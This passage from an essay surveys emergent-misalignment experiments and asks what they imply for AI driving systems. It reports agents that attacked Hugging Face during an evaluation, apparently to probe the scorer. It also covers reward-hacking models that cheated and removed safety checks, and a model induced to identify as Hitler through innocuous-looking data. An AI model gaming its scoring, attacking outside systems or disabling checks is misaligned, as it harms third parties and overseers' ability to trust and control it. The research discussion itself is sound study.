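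Agents also seemed interested in scoring in an incident outside these experiments. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This resembles what Ngo and colleagues had warned about, that a network might come to aim at the feedback mechanism. But one incident is not enough to establish which part of the agents' training produced this apparent aim, or whether it would persist in other situations.

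### Narrow tasks that do no harm

Most of these experiments used data that researchers had made bad on purpose, whereas companies training driving systems try to collect examples of good driving. Experiments on harmless narrow tasks are therefore a better comparison with driving, and their results are mixed.

Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training answers did not harm anyone or disobey the user, but the trained model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard questions on average. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect. One commenter asked whether the model had learned to be evil or just to say unpopular things, since many of the test answers were both.

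*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports harmful outputs after training on harmless answers about excrement. When Gupta and colleagues repeated this experiment and Woodruff's on a small Llama model, 4.52% and 5.88% of coherent responses were misaligned, respectively. They treat these rates as a baseline for the misalignment that unusual but harmless training can cause. If training on bad data produces a rate no higher than this baseline, the badness of the data can't explain the whole result.

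Other odd datasets had weaker effects. *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment* trained a model on answers in the style of non-dual spirituality, which denies a division between the self and the world, and found no emergent misalignment. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* found that a model trained to swear became less polite in general, but mostly in harmless ways, much like a person who swears a lot. This fits the idea that a model picks up a character from its examples, and shows that the character need not be dangerous.

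A model can also take on a dangerous character from data that looks harmless. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Owain Evans, who co-wrote the Nature paper, describes training a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a person's favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as him. Checking each example separately would have revealed nothing wrong.

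Ordinary human work with ordinary mistakes may be the most relevant comparison for recorded driving. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to mathematics problems, on vulnerable code from real projects, and on good human answers. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also becoming incoherent. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, the misalignment rate was below 1% for every dataset. Models trained on the bad datasets were only slightly and inconsistently more misaligned than those trained on the good ones, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

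This is reassuring for a model that copies human drivers, since most of their errors are honest mistakes too. It leaves open what a large collection of deliberately reckless driving would do, and Wang and colleagues say that clearly malicious human data might still cause broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning raises a separate problem, because a car rewarded for slipping past a red-light line has been trained to exploit its scoring, much as the programming models were.

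### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If training on one bad habit can make a model worse in general, training on one good habit might make it better. In Wang and colleagues' retraining experiment, training on correct health advice reduced misbehaviour on other subjects, which supports this. But GPT-4o had been well behaved before the researchers trained it on insecure code, so the health advice may have restored its earlier behaviour, which is easier than creating good behaviour in a model that never had it.

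*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether good behaviour learned in early training protects a model during later narrow training. One of the four models it compared had extra material in its early training to encourage good behaviour. That model was less misaligned at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.

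In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the possibility of good traits spreading "a positive update, albeit a minor one". They think it could make relatively weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but doubt it would make a superintelligence safe. One reason is that the network's idea of goodness may differ from real goodness in ways that matter once a system pursues that idea hard. They cite Llama 2's refusal to explain how to gut a fish, which it called unethical, as a sign that models struggle with trade-offs people find obvious.

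Their other reason is that a model can represent goodness without being reliably guided by it. They point out that a little training can make a model profess good or bad values, and ask what determines which character it adopts. This ease of switching is good evidence against treating a model's pleasant character as permanent. It counts equally against the claim that narrow training creates lasting bad motives, since a few hundred examples can reverse those too.

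### Is emergent misalignment a taste?

The experiments show clearly that a model can learn more from a narrow task than its trainers intended. They give much weaker evidence that it acquires a taste, which would require it to steer toward some outcome. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse rather than goal-directed, and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation. A referee was not fully convinced by this distinction and suggested that the model had inferred a hidden objective from its training. To decide between these views, researchers would need to see whether a model keeps pursuing the same bad outcome when something gets in its way, which a single answer recommending a bank robbery does not show.

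The reward-hacking models come somewhat closer, because cheating and removing safety checks both help achieve an assigned objective. But the flawed grader rewarded the cheating, so the models' original cheating habit was not an unintended response to a correct reward. Only its spread to other situations went beyond what training directly rewarded.

None of these experiments trained a language model to drive. A model that starts from random weights and is trained only on driving has not learned any human characters, so this mechanism should not affect it. A driving system built on a general model may have learned such characters, but the lists of positions and accelerations it is trained to output look very different from conversation. If Li and colleagues are right about similarity, fine-tuning on those lists should have little effect on how the model talks and more effect on how it drives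 in situations close to its training.

Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a general model on careful driving and another on deliberately aggressive driving, using the same roads and output format. They could then compare how the copies answer passengers' questions, schedule trips and respond to requests to disable a safety check. A difference between the copies would show that the driving training had affected abilities the model had before fine-tuning.
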